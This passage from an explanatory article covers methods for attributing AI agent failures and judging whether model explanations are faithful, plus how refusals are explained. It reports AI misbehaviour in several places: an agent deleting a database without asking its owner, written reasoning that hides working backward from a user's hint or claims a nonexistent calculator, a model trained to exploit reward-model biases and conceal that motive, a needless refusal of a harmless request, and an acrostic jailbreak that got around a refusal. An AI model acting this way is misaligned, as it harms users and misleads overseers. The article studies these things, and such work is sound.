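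Either rule gives all the responsibility to one step, although the failure needed two. Shah also calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the people or events that contributed to it. To find a step's share, we keep the original actions one step at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the failure rate rises when we keep that step's action.

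For the clean-up run, we can leave out steps 1 and 3, whose shares are zero:

| Mistakes kept from the original run | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| The short search (step 2) | 10% |
| Skipping the owner (step 4) | 50% |
| Both | 100% |

Step 2 adds 5 percentage points if it is kept first and 50 if it is kept after step 4, so its share is the average, 27.5 points. Step 4 adds 45 points if it is kept first and 90 if it is kept after step 2, so its share is 67.5 points. Together, the two shares account for the whole rise from 5% to 100%.

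When a failure needs two mistakes, the rarer one gets the larger share, so the method favours abnormal steps without needing a definition of normal. Like selection by frequency, it misses mistakes the agent always makes. If the agent searched only one month in *every* run, resampling step 2 would never change the outcome and the step's share would be zero, although a longer search would still have saved the data.

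Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one, the failure required two equally likely mistakes, and a third step was irrelevant. The correct shares were 0.455, 0.455 and 0, and the method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. These tests show that the calculation works, but not that the method finds causes in real logs. Rerunning real agents is also risky when their tools have lasting effects, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools. The company's engineers would likewise need to use a copy of the database, since the agent could delete it in any of the hundred reruns.

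### Deciding what the step should have been

Every method that corrects a step needs a standard for what the correct step would be. Suppose the company's policy says that a database is unused if nobody has queried it for a month. In that case, the agent did what it should have done at step 2, and the policy was wrong. The only mistaken step is step 4.

Step 3 raises the opposite problem. Given the search results, the agent was right to put the database on its list. But a version of step 3 that left it off would have saved the data, so CausalFlow could give the step a score of 1. An engineer who read only the score might try to fix a step that worked properly.

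The benchmark's logs include real cases open to this kind of dispute. CHIEF's developers describe one in which a planning agent noted that a place had to be within a five-minute walk, but the web-browsing agent ignored this. They say it is unclear whether the planner should have passed the requirement on more explicitly or the browser should have followed it. The answer depends on how the designers divided the work between the two agents, and the log may not record that.

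Resampling needs a standard only for the final outcome, which is usually easier to agree on. Among the other methods, CHIEF at least writes down its standards, so engineers can check them.

### Causes that are not steps

A method that has to name a step will name one even when the best repair lies elsewhere. Several conditions outside the four steps may have helped to delete the accountants' data:

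- The agent had permission to delete a database without the owner's approval.
- The log-search tool may show only the last month unless the user changes a setting.
- The instructions did not specify how far back to search.
- The agent's training may have rewarded finishing tasks quickly.

If the tool's default setting caused the short search, engineers following the earliest-error rule would still blame the agent for step 2. They might then rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the default setting to cause the same problem for the next agent that uses the tool.

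Some newer datasets cover more of these causes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys eight datasets, including Who&When. One of them, AgentFail, has 307 failures and classifies their root causes by whether they lie in an agent, the workflow that connects the agents, or the platform that runs them. Another, MP-Bench, labels several steps per failure. Qi and colleagues recommend richer measures than accuracy for datasets that record more than one plausible explanation. They also note that researchers still disagree about what attribution should identify, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

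Engineers can test some of the conditions outside the steps by rerunning the agent. Shah's software can change a tool's result, edit the text the agent could see, or switch models partway through. If the agent searches the whole year once the tool shows it, the engineers should repair the tool. If a different model asks the accountants first, the failure depends partly on the original model, but the engineers still won't know what in its training or internal workings led it not to ask them.

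## Whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model

An engineer who wants to know why the clean-up agent skipped the accountants can examine the language model that runs it or ask the model for an explanation. Either method may give her a condition that played no part in the failure. Suppose labels had no effect on the model in the original deletion case. Anyone who selects causes by abnormality would still cite the missing label, because missing labels are rare, but the agent would have deleted the data even with the label in place.

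Every rule for choosing among causes depends on the candidates being actual causes. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output. One that reports a real influence but leaves out several others is partly faithful.

### Words that favoured the wrong answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Contrastive attribution takes the score of the wrong token the model wrote, subtracts the score of a correct alternative, and divides the difference among the parts of the input.

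The scoring rule from the section on contrast cases gives a small example. That agent guessed when its score was above 0.5, and the deleted database scored 0.7, so guessing won by 0.2. Three amounts add up to this margin:

- The 60 days without a query contributed +0.6.
- The one connected application contributed −0.1.
- The fixed part of the rule, after subtracting the threshold, contributed −0.3.

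The idle time counted towards guessing and the application towards asking. A language model doesn't compute a simple sum like this, so researchers work backwards from the output through its layers, treating each layer as roughly linear.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the method to failures on four standard benchmarks. In one case, they asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without any commas. It wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and", which would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in this model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

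Another prompt asked for a program that lists the even digits between two numbers, whichever is given first. The small model started its loop at the first number instead of the smaller one. The attribution showed a strong influence from an irrelevant fragment of the prompt, an opening bracket followed by the letter "a".

Only about 196 of the 926 failures the researchers collected were suitable for this analysis, and the share ranged from 17% for agent tasks to 41% for mathematics. To qualify, a failure needed a single alternative token that would put the model back on a correct path. The wrong token also had to lead by more than one logit, which makes it at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. The wrong token was the earliest one at which the output left a correct path, which is the same earliest-error rule that Zhang and colleagues use for agents. A failure that builds up over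 several steps may have no such token.

Among the suitable failures in instruction following, agent tasks and coding, attributing the model's output to input words usually revealed a recognisable pattern, most often too little weight on relevant words. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 but continued with a 0 instead of a 1, the kind of calculation error that no word in the prompt explains.

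Saying that a model gave some words "too little weight" is partly a judgement about what should have happened. Two of the researchers read the results and decided which words ought to have mattered, so their diagnosis relies on a norm, as citing the abnormal condition does. In a more direct test, masking an average of about two of the most influential words was enough to move the model away from its wrong token. This is good evidence that those words helped cause the error, though the model's new token could also be wrong. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind today's agents.

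### Copying values from a successful run

Activation patching directly changes the model's internal values, called activations. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on a prompt it handles well, saving its activations, and on an altered version of that prompt. They then run the altered prompt again, replace some of its activations with the saved ones, and see how far the good behaviour returns.

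Suppose the agent's model gives deletion a probability of 10% when the database has a label and 80% when it doesn't. The engineers copy the values at one layer from the labelled run into the unlabelled one, and the probability of deletion falls from 80% to 24%. This removes 56 of the 70 percentage points between the two runs, or 80% of the difference.

The method therefore has a built-in foil. If the two runs differ only in the label, patching can locate only what the label changes. If the engineers instead use a run in which the instructions told the agent to ask, they will find where the model processes that instruction. The comparison doesn't show the role of anything the runs share, including the model's training. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* notes that the altered prompt essentially defines the task, and uses two kinds of altered prompt for multiple-choice questions. One swaps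 the letter beside the correct answer, and the other swaps the answer's content.

Overwriting values, or patching, can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) describes three controls: copying values from the same run, which should change nothing; copying values from an unrelated problem; and overwriting an unrelated passage of the same length. Patching is strong evidence only if it has a larger effect than all three controls.

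Patching could help with failures like the forbidden comma. A model may fail to represent the instruction, or it may represent the instruction but not act on it, and these faults could need different repairs. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests for the second fault by copying values from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly. The researchers decided in advance that the copied values had to shift the model's preference between the correct answer and a tempting shortcut by at least a set amount when the constraint applied, and by no more than that amount when the constraint had been removed. Without the second condition, a patch that pushed every answer in the same direction would pass.

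*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to say a particular word. Successes and failures diverge in the model's late layers, but this is only a correlation. The researchers therefore copy values from runs without the instruction into runs with it, one layer at a time, for 250 prompts. If replacing a layer's values makes the forbidden word less likely, the values that the instruction produced there were promoting that word.

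The main practical difficulty is finding a successful run to compare with the failed one. Tan and colleagues point out that a suitable pair of prompts is often hard to construct for a real failure. An engineer with one log of a deletion would have to invent a nearly identical prompt that makes the agent ask before deleting, and her choice of prompt would partly determine the explanation she gets.

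### Tracing an invented fact

Attribution graphs try to show the steps between the input and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each token separately. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt and record the active features. They also add correction terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
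3. They draw an arrow from one feature to another and give it a size, which is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. They remove the features and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and arrows' endpoints, while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They suppress or boost features in the original model to check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

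Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state, although the graph also contained a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

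The researchers used the same method to help explain an invented fact. They asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one he did not write. When they asked about a lesser-known researcher, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one.

According to the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with users. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Because the arrows into a feature add up, invented numbers can show how this goes wrong. Suppose that the "can't answer" features become active when their total input is above 1:

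| Person in the question | Default input | Input from "known answer" features | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown person | +3 | 0 | 3 | The model declines |
| Michael Jordan | +3 | −4 | −1 | The model answers correctly |
| Andrej Karpathy | +3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | The model invents a paper |

The model recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to suppress its usual caution, but it could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the model eventually declined to answer. It also invented a paper for the less well-known researcher when they activated these features for him.

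These experiments show that the "known answer" features were a but-for cause of the invention. The features explain why the model answered rather than declining, but not why it chose that paper rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. The changes needed to alter the model's behaviour were large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

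### Refusals and a cause that was absent

Lindsey and colleagues also examined refusals. Claude declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, although it would advertise either product alone. The researchers traced refusals back from the "I" in "I apologize" and found features that represent particular dangers, which feed into features that represent harmful requests in general. They suspect that the model learns about the dangers from ordinary text and connects them to refusal in later training.

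One failure to refuse was harder to trace. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words, then asked Claude to assemble the word and explain how to make one. Claude spelled the word and began to answer before stopping at the next sentence.

The graph showed that the model had assembled the word "bomb" from its letters without first representing its meaning. But it did not show why the model failed to refuse after writing the word, because a graph contains only active features, and the features that should have produced a refusal were inactive or nearly so. The researchers found a likely explanation by comparing the graph with one for a direct request, which the model refused immediately. In the failed case, the model had apparently not connected the bomb with the request to make something.

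Researchers tested this by boosting a "make a bomb" feature as the model wrote "bomb". The model could then refuse immediately. Boosting more general bomb features never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The researchers could see the omission only because they had a contrast case.

These successes are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs show which information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. An engineer whose agent ignored a label in its input would want to know why.

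Tan and colleagues' newer work on benchmark failures traces whole internal states instead of individual features. This loses some detail but makes it possible to handle longer inputs, such as agent tasks that average over 12,000 tokens. In one case, a model had finished repeating a user's request and should have started its answer with an angle bracket. Instead, it wrote "First", a word from the instructions. Support for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16, but contributions from "First" at layers 18, 20 and 23 overtook it. The trace describes well how the error developed, but gives an engineer little idea of what to repair.

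### Causes outside the model

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, separate causes that affect how an AI system represents the world from causes that affect only what happens next. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car speeds up, hits a bump it could not detect, and crashes into a wall. The debris is a representation cause because it changed how the car represented the sign. The bump is an external cause because the crash would not have happened without it, but the car would still have misread the sign.

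In the deletion case, the missing label is a representation cause if the model reads labels. The write access is probably an external cause. Unless the agent checked its permissions first, its model would have produced the same command without write access, and the database would have blocked it. The model's internal values would be identical up to that point in the runs with and without write access, so copying them from one run to the other would change nothing. Interpretability methods would not find this cause however much they improved, so the explanation has to get it from the records of the wider system.

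Each method leaves the reader to infer part of what happened inside the model. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a cat a carnivore. If an explanation reports only that the model detected whiskers, the reader will assume it detected the cat's whiskers, when it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. If the explanation instead cites a training picture of a tiger, the reader can't tell whether the model detected the striped fur or something else the animals share.

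They therefore recommend reporting the cause, the representation it produced and the contrast case together, and labeling external causes as external. They consider faithfulness useful but not necessary. In their view, an explanation succeeds if a reasonable search finds nothing that contradicts the reader's understanding of the system. That may be enough for everyday use, but an overseer often needs an explanation to hold in cases nobody has tried yet.

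### Reasoning written on the way to an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer can read this without special tools, and it would be an ideal explanation if it always showed how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with a graph of its internal computation, and found that the two matched in one case and differed in two. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

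In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but it had got that number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Its written steps start from the cosine, although the model had worked backward from the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. In the square root case, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

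This last test doesn't require access to the model's internals. An overseer who suspects that a hint influenced an answer can change the hint and see whether the reasoning changes too. But she has to suspect the right hint. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess in advance, and their graph did not show why the model attended to the suggestion.

### Supplying the fact that a model called missing

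People can also ask a model to explain a decision after it has made one. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the reply is unlikely to reflect real introspection. The model generates its explanation by the same process as its decision, without access to a record of how it made that decision.

That is a reason for doubt, but some stated reasons are easy to test. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate is a missing fact, we can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with open models that answered questions from short profiles of people and films. In one example, a model's stated reason for rejecting the film *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a false sentence saying that the director had died in 2010,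 and the model switched to that film. The sentence didn't need to be true, because the test only had to supply the missing information.

A model might switch just because somebody edited the profile. Rastogi therefore also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and adding both sentences to a candidate that the model had not mentioned. The table shows how many more switches to the edited candidate each change produced, in percentage points worked out from the paper's counts:

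| Models and number of candidates | Missing fact rather than irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | The same comparison, at an unmentioned candidate | Irrelevant sentence at the rejected rather than the unmentioned candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Three other models, four candidates | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| First three models, six candidates | 3 | 3 | 5 |

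Only three of these nine differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests: the 5 points in the first row, and the second and third figures in the last row. The second of those depended on one model. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect at the rejected candidate than at an unmentioned one. In a test without the irrelevant sentence, this difference could easily have looked like evidence that the stated reason mattered.

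Models usually kept rejecting the candidate after the missing fact was supplied, switching to it 59 times across 594 questions about the order of dates. The stated reasons may still have been true, because a candidate can have several faults and fixing one may not be enough. *The Hole in the Wall*, for example, wasn't one of the two films in the question, so a model that read carefully would have kept rejecting it.

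Other stated reasons were wrong. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were that the profile lacked a fact it actually contained. An overseer can catch that kind of error by reading the input.

The added facts and the irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they fitted the text, which may explain some of the effect. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. An early version of the paper's software misread 17% of the answers it could check, often by recording the option that the model had just rejected. Left uncorrected, the error would have raised the number of significant results from four to six out of twelve comparisons.

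### Asking what would have changed the answer

An engineer could instead ask the agent what would have made it behave differently. The answer is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues compute such explanations with an optimiser, but here the model generates one from its own description of itself.

An agent's account of what would have changed its decision can be uninformative or wrong. Under the scoring rule, the agent guessed after the database had been idle for 60 days and would have asked after 40. If it replies that it would have asked had someone queried the database yesterday, it is right, but the engineer learns almost nothing about where the limit lies. The agent would be wrong to reply that 50 idle days would have been enough to make it ask, because the score would still be 0.6.

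*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models made both kinds of error. The models used two to four facts to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers asked each model for a prediction on every possible combination of those facts, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer.

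When asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked. On the income questions, 97% of the suggestions worked. But across all the tasks, only about 3% of the suggestions were the smallest possible change. In 46% of cases where a house's predicted price had to rise above the limit, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house available, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

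When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. On the income questions, the share of suggestions that worked fell to 36%, and only about 15% of suggestions across all tasks were exactly right. Random variation in the models' predictions doesn't explain this, because in a test with one model, 91% of the failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

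Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten models edited film reviews and short pairs of sentences to change their own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their models were all fairly large, while these ranged from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. The tasks also differed, since replacing "terrible" with "great" is easier than finding the exact income at which a prediction changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

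In the same study, asking a model first for the main reason behind its answer made its edits smaller, and the edits more closely matched the words that people considered important, but fewer of them changed the answer. Explanations can therefore become more convincing to readers while becoming less faithful.

### Training models to report what influenced them

If models explain their decisions inaccurately, developers could try to train them to do better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning for this. The researchers change one factor in a prompt and record whether the decision changes (I = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether the model's explanation mentions the factor (M = 1 if it does, 0 if not). The model receives a reward when M = I, so it should learn to mention factors that affect its decision and leave out those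 that don't.

For the deletion agent, engineers could add or remove the label in thousands of test runs and reward the agent for citing it only when it changed what the agent did. This builds a but-for test into training, and like other such tests, it covers only the factors that engineers think of changing. The proposal therefore includes tests on unfamiliar data and other kinds of prompt changes, where a model that had merely learned to mention labels should do badly.

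Training can also make a model's account of itself less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had also penalised it for mentioning those biases, so it kept its motives secret when asked. Features related to the biases were active in all 100 short conversations that the researchers checked, whatever the topic. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%, which is evidence of a motive that the model would not have disclosed.

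## Explaining refusals and denied requests

An accurate explanation of why a system denied a request can still be useless to the person who receives it. That person mostly wants to know what would change the answer, and the true reason doesn't always tell them. How much anyone can tell them depends on what made the decision.

### Three sources of a refusal

A language model can refuse a request when no written rule settles the case, as one did when a user asked how to "kill" a Python process. Nobody can then look up the reason, but researchers can trace some refusals to features inside the model, and users can reword the request to see what changes the response. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because such explanations often mispredict what would change the answer.

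A filter outside the model can also block a request or an answer. The company that runs the filter can see that it was triggered and rerun it on edited versions of the text, but the user may see only an error message. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a safety filter blocked about 2% of them. If the user asks the model why, the model can only guess unless the company has given it the filter's result.

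In other cases, explicit rules determine the decision and a language model only puts it into words. For example, an agency may apply eligibility rules for food assistance, or access-control software may decide whether an engineer can edit a document. A computer can work out every reason for such a decision and check whether following a piece of advice would reverse it, so these denials are the best cases for testing explanations.

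### A true reason that leads to a second denial

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either one makes the family ineligible under the federal rules.

Arunkumar gave the rules and the application to Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. Its explanation, that the family's assets exceed the limit, was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will deny the application because the family owns a home.

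The explanation lacks what Arunkumar calls recourse validity. Let x be the application and D(x) the decision on it. C is the set of facts that the explanation cites, and G is the set of facts that make up the request itself. The applicant may change only the cited facts that are not part of the request:

Δ = C ∖ G

The explanation is recourse-valid if some application y differs from x only in the facts in Δ, and D(y) = allow.

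Leaving out G matters because a student who applies for one kind of grant isn't helped by hearing that she could have had another. One of the systems in the study checks engineers' requests to run software with special privileges. Its rules don't apply to updates, so changing a denied request to an update would reverse the denial, but the engineer would then be asking for something else.

A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. The family's application has two reasons, each a single fact. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason, by the same hitting-set argument as for the car crashes. Citing a single reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others.

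Suppose access-control software refuses an engineer's request for two reasons. The first is that she is outside the database team and has no ticket. The second is that she is outside the team and it is a weekend. Joining the team would remove both reasons, so she needs to hear only one of them in full.

### How the four answers fare

An explanation that cites only the abnormal condition would tell the family applying for housing about either their assets or their home, whichever problem is rarer among applicants. If they addressed only that problem, their next application would also fail.

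Comparing the denied application with an approved one works better. For each reason this family was denied, any approved family that asked for the same thing must differ in at least one of the facts behind that reason, or it would have been denied too. The full list of differences is therefore always recourse-valid, but it may include facts that did not affect the decision or that the family cannot change.

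The difference between reproducing an outcome and preventing it is especially important when a request is denied. Gemma's answer is a good sufficient explanation, because high assets alone would produce the denial again. But the family wants to prevent the denial, so they need a necessary explanation, which has to include both facts. A list of all the reasons contains a necessary explanation whenever the family has any way to succeed.

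Models seem to select reasons partly by how much they stand out. Arunkumar also tested an invented policy on what an AI agent may do with its tools. When five open models named only one reason, they most often said that the agent was writing to an unknown domain. For two of them, the second most common reason was an intern's bulk export of financial data. Three of the models still favoured both rules after Arunkumar moved them to the middle of the list.

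### What the study found

The main study used seven rule systems. Three cover US benefits: food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four control access to documents, code and computing clusters. Arunkumar drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one from each system, for a total of 420 cases.

Twenty language models then explained the denials five times for each prompt, producing 141,750 explanations. The larger models explained only the cases with several reasons. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, and others asked for every reason or for an explanation addressed to the applicant. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated check on recourse for 95% of them.

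The rules alone show how common the problem could be. In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the denials that had several reasons. In the seventh, which controls access to code, one reason was always enough because the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

These percentages give every combination of facts equal weight. They don't show how many real applicants have several reasons against them.

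Arunkumar uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well checking an explanation for truth predicts whether it will help. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse scores better on the check than a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting as half. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

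For a yes-or-no check, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the pass rates of useful and useless explanations. If 96% of useful explanations and 10% of useless ones cite a true reason, AUROC is 0.5 + (0.96 − 0.10)/2 = 0.93. If 90% of each group does, it is 0.5.

For the 11 smallest models, citing a true reason predicted recourse well when a denial had one reason (AUROC 0.93) but no better than chance when it had several (AUROC 0.49). Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason still left the applicant with no way to succeed, so the low AUROC does not mean that the models were citing false reasons.

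Larger models did better, and so did models that reasoned before answering, but all of them found long lists of reasons harder. The table shows the share of explanations that were recourse-valid:

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every reason | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
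| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The frontier group included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the most capable models in the study had not eliminated the problem.

A company might use another language model to check explanations before sending them, but this is useful only if it asks the model whether acting on the explanation would work. Three models that judged whether the reasons were correct rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly, but their ratings barely predicted recourse (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67, so a company would have to test its judge first.

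### From every reason to advice that works

The simplest improvement was adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the denial. This raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had room to improve. The frontier models gained at most 5 points. The small models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 cited facts to 4.6, and most of these models cited more facts unrelated to the denial.

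Telling three small models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. Having them write for the applicant instead of the audit log didn't help either while explanations were limited to four sentences. Removing that limit added 10 to 25 points. Short explanations seem to have failed largely because they had no room for the other reasons.

A company that owns the rules can avoid most of this by computing the reasons and giving them to the model. When given the reasons, the three small models gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. Without the rules, even a strong model's explanation is a guess. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of cases with the policy and 58% without it. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%.

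Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because it requires only that *some* change to the cited facts would work, whether or not the explanation's advice includes that change. An explanation could cite both the family's assets and its home, with its only advice being to spend some savings. Arunkumar therefore extracted the proposed changes from the explanations and applied exactly those.

Across the 13 models that wrote to the applicant, 37% to 95% of explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of cases. Every model's advice worked less than four-fifths as often as its recourse validity would suggest.

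Sometimes no advice can work, because applicants can't be expected to change facts such as their age or citizenship. With such facts held fixed, between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons in the three benefit systems could not be reversed. For these applicants, an honest explanation would include that fact instead of advice to fix their savings. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models did this.

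The study involved no real applicants and used simplified versions of the original rule systems. It is strong evidence that a true explanation can fail, because the argument follows from the rules themselves, but weaker evidence about how often people lose benefits this way. Arunkumar cites earlier user studies of denials with a single reason, in which lists of reasons helped people get a different decision as often as counterfactual explanations did.

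Existing law may not prevent the problem. Regulation B, a US rule on credit, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for turning someone down. According to the official guidance, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender who follows this guidance could turn an applicant down for five reasons and tell her only four. If she fixed those four, she would be turned down again because of the fifth.

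### How models word their refusals

When a model refuses on its own judgement, there is no list of rules to compare its answer with. Li and colleagues instead classified what models say. Of the 3,200 responses to their harmful requests, 77% were messages that did not comply. They sorted these by the reason given:

- About 70% appealed to ethics or law, for example by calling the request harmful or illegal.
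- About 23% gave no substantive reason.
- About 6% cited the model's own rules or its developer's policies.
- About 1% claimed that the model was unable to do the task.

GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. It agreed with human coders about the reason for 72 of the 77 refusals they checked.

Models differed greatly in how they explained refusals. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

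These categories differ greatly in how much they help the user. A refusal that cites a policy gives the user something to look up or contest. An ethical objection implies that the request itself is the problem, so the user may conclude that only a different request would succeed. That explanation is fair if the request really is harmful, as these were, but it would mislead someone who only needed to explain a harmless purpose.

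About 55% of the models' refusals proposed another topic or task, and 39% supplied safer information straight away. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues did not test how users react to these refusals.

### What a reason does for the person refused

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight responses each while imagining that they had an innocent or malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or to offend people.

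People rated full answers best and flat refusals worst. Adding a reason to a refusal improved ratings somewhat, mostly because people found the response more transparent. Among the refusals, people preferred partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything that someone could act on. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined motive for the request made little difference.

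*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies in which people also generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives.

Giving a reason for a refusal may help less if refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 factual questions. Some groups saw two refusals and others saw four. The refusals either gave no reason or stated that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

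When there were two refusals, giving the reason for them raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Even with reasons, people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

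The researchers in this experiment decided which questions to refuse and rotated the two scripted reasons among them, so the reasons had no connection with why a given person got no answer. They still raised satisfaction when refusals were rare. A company that judges its refusals by user ratings could therefore end up giving reasons that users like but that don't explain why their requests were refused.

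Nobody in either study tried to reverse a refusal. The ratings show which wording people like, and Arunkumar's programs show which explanations could work. No experiment here connects the two by giving people with legitimate requests different reasons for a refusal and counting how many then get what they asked for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. According to Nolan (2026), the company wanted to teach the model why it should act in certain ways, rather than have it follow a simple list of principles.

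Claude's constitution does not require Claude to explain its refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that lets Claude keep its reasons to itself if it judges this prudent. But Claude must be open that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". If it helps only in part, it should make clear where it falls short. It must not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best.

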